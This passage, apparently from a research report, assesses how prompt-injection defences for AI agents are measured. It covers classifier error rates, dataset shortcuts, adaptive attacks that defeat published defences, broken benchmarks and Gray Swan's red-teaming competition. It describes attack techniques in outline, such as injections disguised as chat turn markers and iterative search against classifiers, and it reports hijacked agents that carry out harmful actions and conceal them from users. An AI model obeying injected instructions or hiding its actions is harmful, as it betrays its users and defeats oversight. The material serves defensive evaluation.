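Microsoft also combines several layers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* (2025) lists a classifier called Prompt Shields, strengthened system prompts, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The article includes no error rates for them. A customer needs separate figures for Prompt Shields because the other layers may contribute very little.

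*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one example, spotlighting, on an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Spotlighting reduced the average success rate of five types of attack only from 33.3% to 29.1%, and it made almost no difference against one of them (46.2% without, 45.7% with). The researchers used their own setup, so the results do not measure Microsoft's product and have no bearing on how well Prompt Shields works.

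Security vendors often publish a score, sometimes on their own benchmark. Wu and Maslowski quote 92.5% for Lakera Guard on a Lakera benchmark and 97.6% for Qualifire's Sentinel on the Qualifire benchmark. ProtectAI's classifier scored 65.2% on the Qualifire benchmark. Sentinel may be the better classifier, but a vendor's benchmark is also likely to resemble the data the vendor used for training.

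### Training on all datasets but one

Researchers usually pool several datasets, train a classifier on most of the items and test it on the rest, so the test items come from the same sources as the training items. If every email from the Enron archive is harmless and every text from a hacking contest is an attack, the classifier can score well by learning to tell the two collections apart, without learning what an injection is.

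To measure how much this inflates the scores, Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. He merged two datasets that were nearly alike, leaving 17. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, indirect injections and ordinary text. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless text. He trained a classifier on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn.

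Fomin's classifiers are probes, like the ones Anthropic uses. He ran each text through the open model Llama 3.1-8B, took the model's internal numerical state at the end of the user's message, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to separate attacks from harmless text. The AUC was 0.996 with the usual mixed split and 0.912 on left-out datasets. This means that the probe ranked an attack below a harmless text in 0.4% of pairs with the mixed split and 8.8% on left-out datasets, or 22 times as often. For probes on three other models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

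For the six datasets with an official test set, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when Fomin left the dataset out of training. The choice of underlying model could matter even more. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, though they had scored 0.996 and 0.998 on the mixed split.

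To see what the probes relied on, Fomin broke the model's internal state down into a large number of features, each of which ideally represents a single concept. For each feature he calculated a retention score,

r = min over datasets i of w(−i) / w

where w is the feature's weight in the full classifier and w(−i) its weight after he removed dataset i from the training data. A feature that represents something common to all attacks should keep its weight whichever dataset is missing. If the score was below 0.5, he classed the feature as a shortcut. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, and one of them kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%.

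The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off affects the result. On Llama, 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. More importantly, when Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall. His data clearly show that the classifiers depend on features specific to certain datasets, but it is less clear how to prevent this. He tried seven remedies, and the best gained 0.7 points.

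Fomin measured this drop on his own probes, not on commercial classifiers, whose training data he did not control. Some of his datasets are also poor. HiddenLayer, a security company with its own injection detector, says public datasets contain outdated attacks, wrong labels and too much material from hacking contests. In one collection of 602,000 prompts, many are only meant to make a model write "I have been PWNED". HiddenLayer advises against using one of Fomin's datasets and recommends caution with two others, including the one with the 25.4-point drop. A classifier may do badly on such a dataset because the labels are odd. But developers train classifiers on the same public material, so its faults can end up in their products.

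### How existing guardrails did on indirect injection

Fomin also ran several existing detectors on his collection. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, he reported that three of them detected 7–37% of indirect attacks on agents. The three were PromptGuard 2, Meta's LlamaGuard, and Llama 3.1-8B simply instructed to label each text safe or unsafe. The table also includes two dedicated injection classifiers and his own probe. The last column gives the precision calculated from the formula, again assuming one injection in 10,000 texts.

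| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 1 in 110 |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Llama as judge | 7.1% | 4.4% | 1 in 6,200 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 1 in 5,250 |
| Deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% | 1 in 8,200 |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% | 1 in 700 |

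Deepset's classifier caught nearly every injection because it flagged most of the texts it was given. One text in 10,000 contains an injection, and among the texts Deepset's classifier flags, the rate is only slightly higher, at one in 8,200. PromptGuard's flags were by far the most reliable, but it missed almost two thirds of the injections.

These figures cover injections in material such as emails, code and tables. Fomin could not test PromptGuard or LlamaGuard on injections in tool output because their input formats have no place for tool descriptions. LlamaGuard's main job is to recognise harmful requests in conversations, and it caught 97.4% of those despite its low recall on injections.

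The 7.1% for Llama as judge mostly reflects the use of one small model with one instruction. In a related test with four different instructions, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With another instruction that included a few examples, it caught 46.0% of injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. Larger models may do better, as Meta's results for AlignmentCheck suggest.

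At PromptGuard's false-positive rate of 0.4%, Fomin's probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections, compared with PromptGuard's 37.3%. The probe looks far better than PromptGuard in the table only because its threshold is looser. In the introduction to the revised version, Fomin claims that probes catch more indirect attacks than all three guardrails at equal false-positive rates, but his own figures contradict this for PromptGuard. At LlamaGuard's false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% and LlamaGuard caught 27.4%.

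PromptGuard's recall was 97.5% on jailbreaks in Meta's test and 37.3% on indirect injections in Fomin's. The type of attack explains part of the gap, but PromptGuard also detected only 48.5% of Fomin's jailbreaks. The stricter threshold would account for some of that shortfall, and the different data probably for much of the rest, so both results can be correct. The test with injected emails is more relevant to a firm whose agent reads email.

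### What happens after an alarm

Even a correct alarm can stop the agent from finishing the user's task. When PromptGuard flags an email or document, the agent in a typical setup never sees any of it, including the part the user needed. He et al. measured this effect with the Qwen3-4B agent on AgentDojo. They tried each attack on 420 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and recorded how often the attack worked and how often the agent finished the user's task.

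| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptGuard | Tasks finished, no defence | Tasks finished, PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 25.2% | 0% | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| InjecAgent | 25.7% | 0% | 46.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatInject | 46.2% | 0.2% | 31.9% | 16.2% |
| ToolKnow | 41.9% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 36.4% |
| ImportantMsgs | 27.4% | 20.0% | 50.5% | 37.6% |

ChatInject disguises an injection by imitating the markers that separate the turns of a chat. PromptGuard detected almost all of these injections and cut the number of successful attacks from 194 to one. But the agent it protected finished only 68 of 420 user tasks (16.19%), compared with 134 for the unprotected agent. PromptGuard blocked fewer injections in the last two attacks in the table, so the agent finished more tasks but more attacks succeeded.

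Blocking an email is better than sending a customer list to a criminal, and for many firms the trade would be worth it. But an attacker who can't take over an agent could still make a shared document unreadable to it by adding a line that sets off the classifier.

Testing the Qwen agent on harmless traffic would not reveal this drawback. Without an attack, the agent finished 62 of 97 tasks with PromptGuard and 60 without it, which is no real difference. With Llama 3.1-8B, however, adding PromptGuard reduced the count from 39 to 31 even without an attack. The column for completed tasks in Meta's LlamaFirewall results also covers only runs without an attack.

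PIPETTE, a defence developed by He and colleagues, trains the agent to ignore the injection and use the rest of the document. Under ChatInject, that agent finished 58.1% of its tasks, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers had an interest in a good result for their method, and both models in this comparison are small. Their explanation for PromptGuard's losses is still convincing, because an agent cannot summarise an email it never receives. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* includes the completion rate among the figures buyers should request from a vendor.

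Because injections are rare, most of the losses in everyday use would come from false alarms, each of which removes a harmless document. If an agent reads 20 web pages per task and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pages, about 18% of tasks will be missing at least one page, assuming independent errors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the figure is still about 8%.

### Should developers publish the error rates?

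A developer has some good reasons to say little about its classifier. An attacker who can see the scores, or who has a copy of the classifier, can reword an injection until its score drops below the threshold. A table of recall by attack type would show attackers which type to choose. HiddenLayer withholds truly dangerous attack examples to avoid helping attackers. Published rates also go out of date quickly if a developer updates its classifier every week.

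A developer can publish the overall recall and false-positive rate without revealing how the classifier works. An attacker who learns that they are, say, 90% and 0.5% can't work out the threshold or which words raise the score. The attacker does learn that about one injection in ten gets through, but could also discover this with a few dozen attempts on their own account. Fomin considered whether his results might help attackers and concluded that defenders gain far more from knowing where their classifiers fail. He released his code but not the trained probes.

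Meta disclosed much more than two percentages when it published PromptGuard 2 itself, which lets criminals test attacks on it in private. Someone could think that decision unwise and still see no harm in publishing the percentages.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a classifier performs badly. A company that disclosed a recall of 37% might attract attackers who would otherwise target someone else. But its customers would have an urgent reason to know, because they could remove the agent's access to payments or confidential files until the classifier improved.

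Frequent updates are a reason to put a date and a version number next to the error rates. Developers already publish attack success rates for products that change just as often. Some evidently have the error rates too. Anthropic reported that the false-positive rate of its browser safeguards had fallen by a factor of 15, which required an estimate of the rate before and after. Publishing those two rates instead of the ratio would have shown customers how many of their pages the safeguards block, without helping anyone write a better injection.

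## What happened when defences were attacked afresh

Many published attack success rates were measured on attacks that already existed, and even a developer that published its classifier's error rates would probably have measured them that way. If a model resists 99% of a fixed attack set, its developer can claim that this version, with these settings, resists these attacks. A customer also needs to know how it would do against an attacker who studies the product and writes new attacks for it. Several research teams have measured the difference by making new attacks on defences that had scored well.

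### CAISI's hijacking experiment

CAISI published an early test of this kind in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Meta later tested PromptGuard 2. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. The staff tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

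The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

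The rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, discussed in the first section, comes from the same experiment. Both figures are averages over five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so they don't show how the tasks differed in success rate or potential harm. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable further attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

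CAISI drew four lessons: keep improving shared benchmarks, adapt the attacks to each new system, report results for each malicious task, and allow repeated attempts. It had already applied the first by spending several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding tasks, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The rates are now out of date because they describe one model, which Anthropic replaced long ago.

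### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in a similar way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three of the defences change the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) and RPO. Three train the model to resist attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Four are classifiers: PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags an attack if the agent still takes the same actions. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt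 injection.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates of 90% or more against ten of the twelve defences. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do the wrong task with just over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

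For AgentDojo, the researchers used a search program in which a language model proposed an attack and revised it based on the result, up to 800 times per scenario. On 80 scenarios, they compared this search with one of the benchmark's ready-made attacks. The last column of the table gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks finished, Gemini |
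|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 57.7% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how little a fixed attack can reveal. The stock attack never worked on this model, even with no defence. A company could have added any of the seven defences, reported that the attack success rate was zero and credited the defence, even though the search program succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

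With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard and MELON stopped the stock attack completely. Most of the others hardly reduced its success rate, so they were already weak in this setup before anyone adapted an attack to them. PIGuard held up best against the search program, but the agent finished only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. However, this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the program did. OpenAI's GPT-Red later did much better than human testers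 in the company's own comparison, so people no longer have a clear lead over programs.

### How far the result applies to products

Of the twelve defences, Google sells one, Model Armor, and Meta uses another, PromptGuard, in its own systems. But Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, while products usually combine several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, though they give no success rates for those attacks.

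Their search program had advantages that a criminal might lack. It received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, and nobody blocked its account. But it rarely needed all 800 attempts. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

The study does not show that every kind of defence fails. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the study's attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent cannot plan everything in advance if its next step depends on what an email says. In tests by He and colleagues with fixed attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%. The agent finished 57.7% of its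 ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it.

Later work also shows that adapting the attack does not always raise the success rate so much. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran several attack programs against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, with no added defence. The stock attack succeeded in four scenarios and the best adaptive program in six, even though it could make more than 500 attempts at each. By comparison, CAISI had seen a sevenfold increase on an older Claude model.

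This is good news for Anthropic's customers, with some reservations. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote the attacks for the best program, and a stronger model might have found more successful attacks. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so any developer can train its models on similar tasks. With six successes in 97 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 13%.

PIPETTE, which He and colleagues developed themselves, also did well. Two search programs with about 250 attempts per task attacked three models protected by PIPETTE and hijacked them in 0% to 10% of 40 tasks. But the programs had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, and such information can help an attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the defence and in 95% when it had full details. PIPETTE's result would be more convincing if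 outsiders attacked it using details of how it works and still rarely succeeded.

### What a count of attacks is worth

A developer may say that it has tested its agent against thousands of attacks. A study by He and colleagues tested whether more attacks are better for training a model, and the result is also relevant to interpreting the number of attacks used in a test.

Researchers used two existing programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. They recorded the result of whichever attack worked best, which was 19 of 40 tasks hijacked for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 of 40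 for the other copy.

The test was small. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates do not apply to ordinary tasks.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four tests. That is correct, but it makes the evidence sound stronger than it is:

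| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith | Hijacked after RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 7,132 | 4,282 | 19/40 | 11/40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 7,132 | 4,282 | 5/40 | 6/40 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,783 | 1,671 | 11/40 | 10/40 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, imitation of good answers | 1,783 | 1,671 | 8/40 | 6/40 |

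On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, so those tests provide little evidence about the effect of size. On Qwen, training on the larger collection gave much worse results with one training method and slightly better results with the other. The attack program built by He and colleagues produced the largest collection for Qwen, with 8,299 attacks, and training on it gave the best results, with eight and one of 40 tasks hijacked under the two methods. So a large collection does no harm in itself, but its size is a poor guide to how well training on it will work.

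The researchers suspect that variety matters more. PISmith and RL-Hammer tended to reuse a technique once it worked. To measure variety, He and colleagues scored how well the techniques in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while their own program's reached about 0.60. But they had used the same scoring method to reward their program for variety, and had not checked the method against human judgement. They do not claim that low variety fully explains the weaker defences.

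Damianakis and Psounis found the same concentration in attacks used for testing. An attack program called Climbing the Hill succeeded in 84.1% of 949 AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, and more than 99% of its successful attacks shared one technique. A model that had learned to resist this technique might block hundreds of these attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks that use other techniques.

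A large test is weaker evidence when many of its attacks are variations of the same few. By the 3/n bound, resisting 7,000 independent attacks supports an upper limit of about 0.04% on the attack success rate, but resisting 7,000 rewordings of 30 attacks supports a limit closer to 10%. A customer told that a product was "tested against thousands of attacks" therefore also needs to know how many different techniques the developer tried.

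*SoK* (2026) proposes counting the classes of attack that a test covers. It sorts injections into six classes, which are divided into narrower techniques. Damianakis and Psounis used a version of this list with 34 techniques. Their program, AutoPI, succeeded with 31 of them and Climbing the Hill with 21. However, AutoPI broke only half as many scenarios in its broadest setting. AutoPI also had an advantage because it used the same list to write its attacks. When the researchers compared 98 successes from each program, AutoPI's lead over the next best program shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

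### When the test itself is broken

An attack can also fail because the agent never received it. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) examined a benchmark in which this had happened to 39 of 43 attacks. The test software recognised only four descriptions of where to put the malicious text. If a scenario used any other wording, the software left the text out, gave no warning and still counted the scenario as an attack.

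An agent that cannot act can look secure too. Shaw gave four models ten trivial tasks that required a tool, such as reading a file. Three models completed all ten, but qwen2.5-coder:7b completed none. It would resist every injection that asks it to send an email because it cannot send one, so Shaw classes its security as unmeasurable.

The errors with the largest effect on the published figures made the agents look weaker. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even when it used that tool for the user's own task. This gave an attack success rate of 21.7% over 258 runs. When Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool, the rate was 1.2%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the benchmark's earlier report put the attack success rate at 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks on that model succeeded, although it read the malicious text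 in 41 of them.

All 43 attacks were fixed in advance, so Shaw does not claim that Llama is safe. In tests by He and colleagues, five other fixed attacks on AgentDojo hijacked the same model in 13.5% of cases on average. Shaw also audited only one benchmark, so it is unknown how common these faults are. CAISI also found bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, and human judges in Nasr and colleagues' contest had to correct some automatic verdicts.

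Two simple checks would expose most cases where a defence only appears to work. The tester can confirm that the agent read the malicious text, as Anthropic did in its May browser test by counting only injections the model had seen. The tester can also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, because an agent's failure to do a task under attack is no evidence of resistance if it can't do the task when asked directly. Damianakis and Psounis ran this second check 50 times for each scenario to estimate how many of the malicious tasks the model could carry out at all.

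### The weakness of adaptive tests

Adaptive tests also have a serious drawback, because their results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. On the same 949 scenarios, attacks on Qwen3.6-35B succeeded between 10.4% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the attacker. The stock attack had the lowest rate, and the rates for adaptive programs started at 24.4%. A developer could choose a weak adaptive attacker and truthfully report a low rate.

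Even the number of attempts is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. With the same amount of computing, a program called PIMiner could make 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI could make 529. A strong general attacker may also miss a weakness that a narrower one finds. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker, which had 150 attempts, in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

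Outsiders also cannot easily repeat such a test. Nasr and colleagues trained one of their attackers from a closed model that had no safety training and that other researchers cannot obtain. Their search program also gave quite different results from run to run, so Spotlighting's apparent benefit for GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%, could be partly luck. Human contests are even harder to reproduce. In the one Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a classifier. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to hijack, and the participants' skill and effort may well have differed between the two challenges.

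A fixed set of attacks avoids much of this, since every model faces the same attacks and anyone with access can run them again. It is useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness, but it does not measure how the model would fare against new attacks. The zero that an outside firm reported for Claude Code's auto mode has the same limit if the 72 scenarios tested contained only attacks written in advance.

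Results from adaptive attacks become usable when testers describe the attacker as carefully as the defence. Testers should state which people or programs attacked, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had and what each attempt cost. Calling an attack "adaptive" is not enough, because researchers use the word both for an attacker who knows the defence and for one who revises attacks after seeing the agent's response. Testers should also report how they chose the scenarios and which techniques they tried, and they should publish the attack program or give it to another tester.

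The most useful number to add is the same attacker's success rate against the undefended model. For the defence MetaSecAlign, Nasr and colleagues report an attack success rate of 96%, while He and colleagues report only 12.5%, using a similar search program with a much smaller language model and fewer attempts. Comparison with the undefended models shows that the defence stopped few attacks in either study. It reduced the rate from 100% to 96% on a large Llama model in the first, and from 17.5% to 12.5% on a small one in the second.

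## The Gray Swan competition, benchmark and public tracker

Nobody can rank models from their developers' own results, because each company chooses its own attackers, scenarios and units. A shared benchmark partly solves this problem by testing every model against the same attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite one from Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company founded in 2023 by Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter. Gray Swan collects attacks in public competitions and builds the benchmark from a selection of them. Since December 2026, it has also published its own tracker of model risks.

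### What counted as a success

In March 2026 Gray Swan reported on a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, computer-use agents, and tool-using agents such as email assistants, shopping bots and smart-home controllers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's post about the results, argues that most earlier research had ignored concealment, although users cannot protect themselves from an attack they never notice. Two automatic judges applied the rule. One checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other, a language model, read the agent's final turn without seeing the attacker's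 text and scored it against criteria written for that scenario.

The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. Roughly 60 succeeded, and they broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, from which Gray Swan left out four scenarios from a preliminary wave. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

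The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the second judge's criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met them in only 23.7% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A firm concerned about losing its customer list should use the higher figures, because being told about the loss afterwards helps it little. With those figures, the gap between the two models narrows from a factor of 17 to about eight.

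Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). But Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were most vulnerable in computer use, where 1.1% and 16.2% of attempts succeeded, respectively. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and suspects that coding looked safer because those transcripts may resemble the models' safety training.

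Gray Swan treats the rates as an upper limit on what a single message can achieve, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. It also asked vendors to switch off classifiers and filters, and it ran the models without extended thinking by default. But the $40,000 in prizes came to less than five dollars per successful attack. A criminal seeking a fraudulent payment would have a stronger incentive, and might not care whether the user found out later.

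Dziemian also reports that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. Participants could reuse a working attack in other scenarios and on other models, so the steady rate is limited evidence that they kept finding new weaknesses. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

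### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Every attack in this set had already worked on at least one model, so attacks succeeded much more often against most models than they had in the competition. They succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

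The results depended heavily on which model an attack had already broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian concludes that an attacker who can break the most resistant model can probably break the rest. The direction of the effect is clear, but 44 attacks from at most 13 scenarios are too few to estimate its size precisely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks of this kind may exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions.

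If testers build a benchmark mostly from attacks they collected on weak models, a strong model will resist nearly all of them, and its score will be a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker who works on it directly.

The reruns also provide the comparison missing from Google's claim about Gemini 3. The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. But the set also included attacks found on the other 12 models, so this bias probably does not explain all of the threefold difference. Google's claim was very likely true, and the best public evidence for it is these reruns, which were done outside Google.

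### Who can see the attacks

Gray Swan divided the data among three groups.

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The evaluation kit (scenarios, judging system, a small sample of attacks) and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B |
| AI developers | Attacks on their own models and on open models |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The full set |

Outsiders can use the kit to set up the same agents, write new attacks and score them with the same judges. This lets them test a newly released model or check whether the judges' verdicts are sensible. They cannot recompute the 0.5%, the 8.5% or any of the transfer rates, because all of these depend on attacks that remain private.

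The 95 public attacks cannot replace them. Gray Swan released these attacks because they had failed against every closed model it tested and so were safe to publish. Another company's closed model would probably resist nearly all of them, whatever its real weaknesses, and the company could truthfully report a robustness score close to 1 on "Gray Swan attacks".

The two government institutes are much better placed to check the results because, according to Dziemian, they can run the complete benchmark without Gray Swan. CAISI, which contributed to the method of analysis, plans to use the data to advise on how to design later competitions and to improve its own security measurements. These plans do not commit it to repeating Gray Swan's results and publishing what it finds. For now, the public has to trust that someone with access would say so if the figures were wrong.

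### From competition to benchmark

The 2026 system cards use later versions of a benchmark that Gray Swan updates with new scenarios and attacks, not the attacks from the 2025 competition. This benchmark replaced an older one that grew out of that competition, for which Gray Swan (2025) reported 44 target behaviours, 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

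For the early 2026 version, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. The organisers then removed duplicates, so that 63 copies of one template would not count as 63 attacks. From the rest, they selected 1,130 that worked on many of the target models. Anthropic writes "we selected", so it is unclear whether its own staff or Gray Swan's chose them.

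The benchmark uses attacks that work on many models, so one model's quirks don't dominate the test. But an attacker who targets a single product will look for that product's quirks, and the benchmark contains few attacks that exploit them. Anthropic flags a related bias for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. Its score is therefore not directly comparable with those of models that participants never attacked.

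Testers then run the attacks on each model and estimate success within k attempts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI prints a formula, but there is a standard one. If a scenario has n attacks and c of them work on the model, the chance that k attacks drawn at random include at least one that works is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester calculates this for each scenario and averages the results. An "attempt" here is therefore a draw from a fixed list. The attacker learns nothing from a failure.

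This makes it possible to estimate how few successful attacks produced the best scores. With 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, each scenario has about 40. If one of the 40 works, the chance of success within 15 attempts is 15/40, or 37.5%, which adds 1.3 percentage points to the average across scenarios. Anthropic reported success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If every scenario had the same number of attacks and each attack ran once, the 0.2% would correspond to exactly two successes out of 1,130. If both were in the same scenario, the rate within 15 attempts would be 2.2%, close to the published figure.

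By the same calculation, about six attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which had a 0.5% attack success rate on one attempt, and about 35 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a 3.1% rate. The difference between Sol and either Claude model is far too large to be due to chance. But the difference between about six successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and two on Opus 5 could be due to chance, so this benchmark adds little to the evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. Anthropic also wrote that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. One more successful attack on Opus 5, in a scenario where none had yet succeeded, would have raised its 15-attempt rate to about 3.3% and lowered the ratio to six.

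Anthropic had adopted the new benchmark partly because it gave more signal than the old one. By July there were perhaps two successful attacks left against Anthropic's best model, so the new benchmark was already close to the point at which Anthropic had retired the old one.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July, Anthropic reported a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for OpenAI's Sol. In September, OpenAI reported 27.0% for the same model on what both companies call Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Companies rarely publish a worse figure for their own model than a competitor has. The companies' documents explain part of the difference.

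| | Anthropic's card, July | OpenAI's card, September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Competitions they came from | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| How the tester ran Sol | Public endpoint, safeguards unknown | Not specified |
| Sol, success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |

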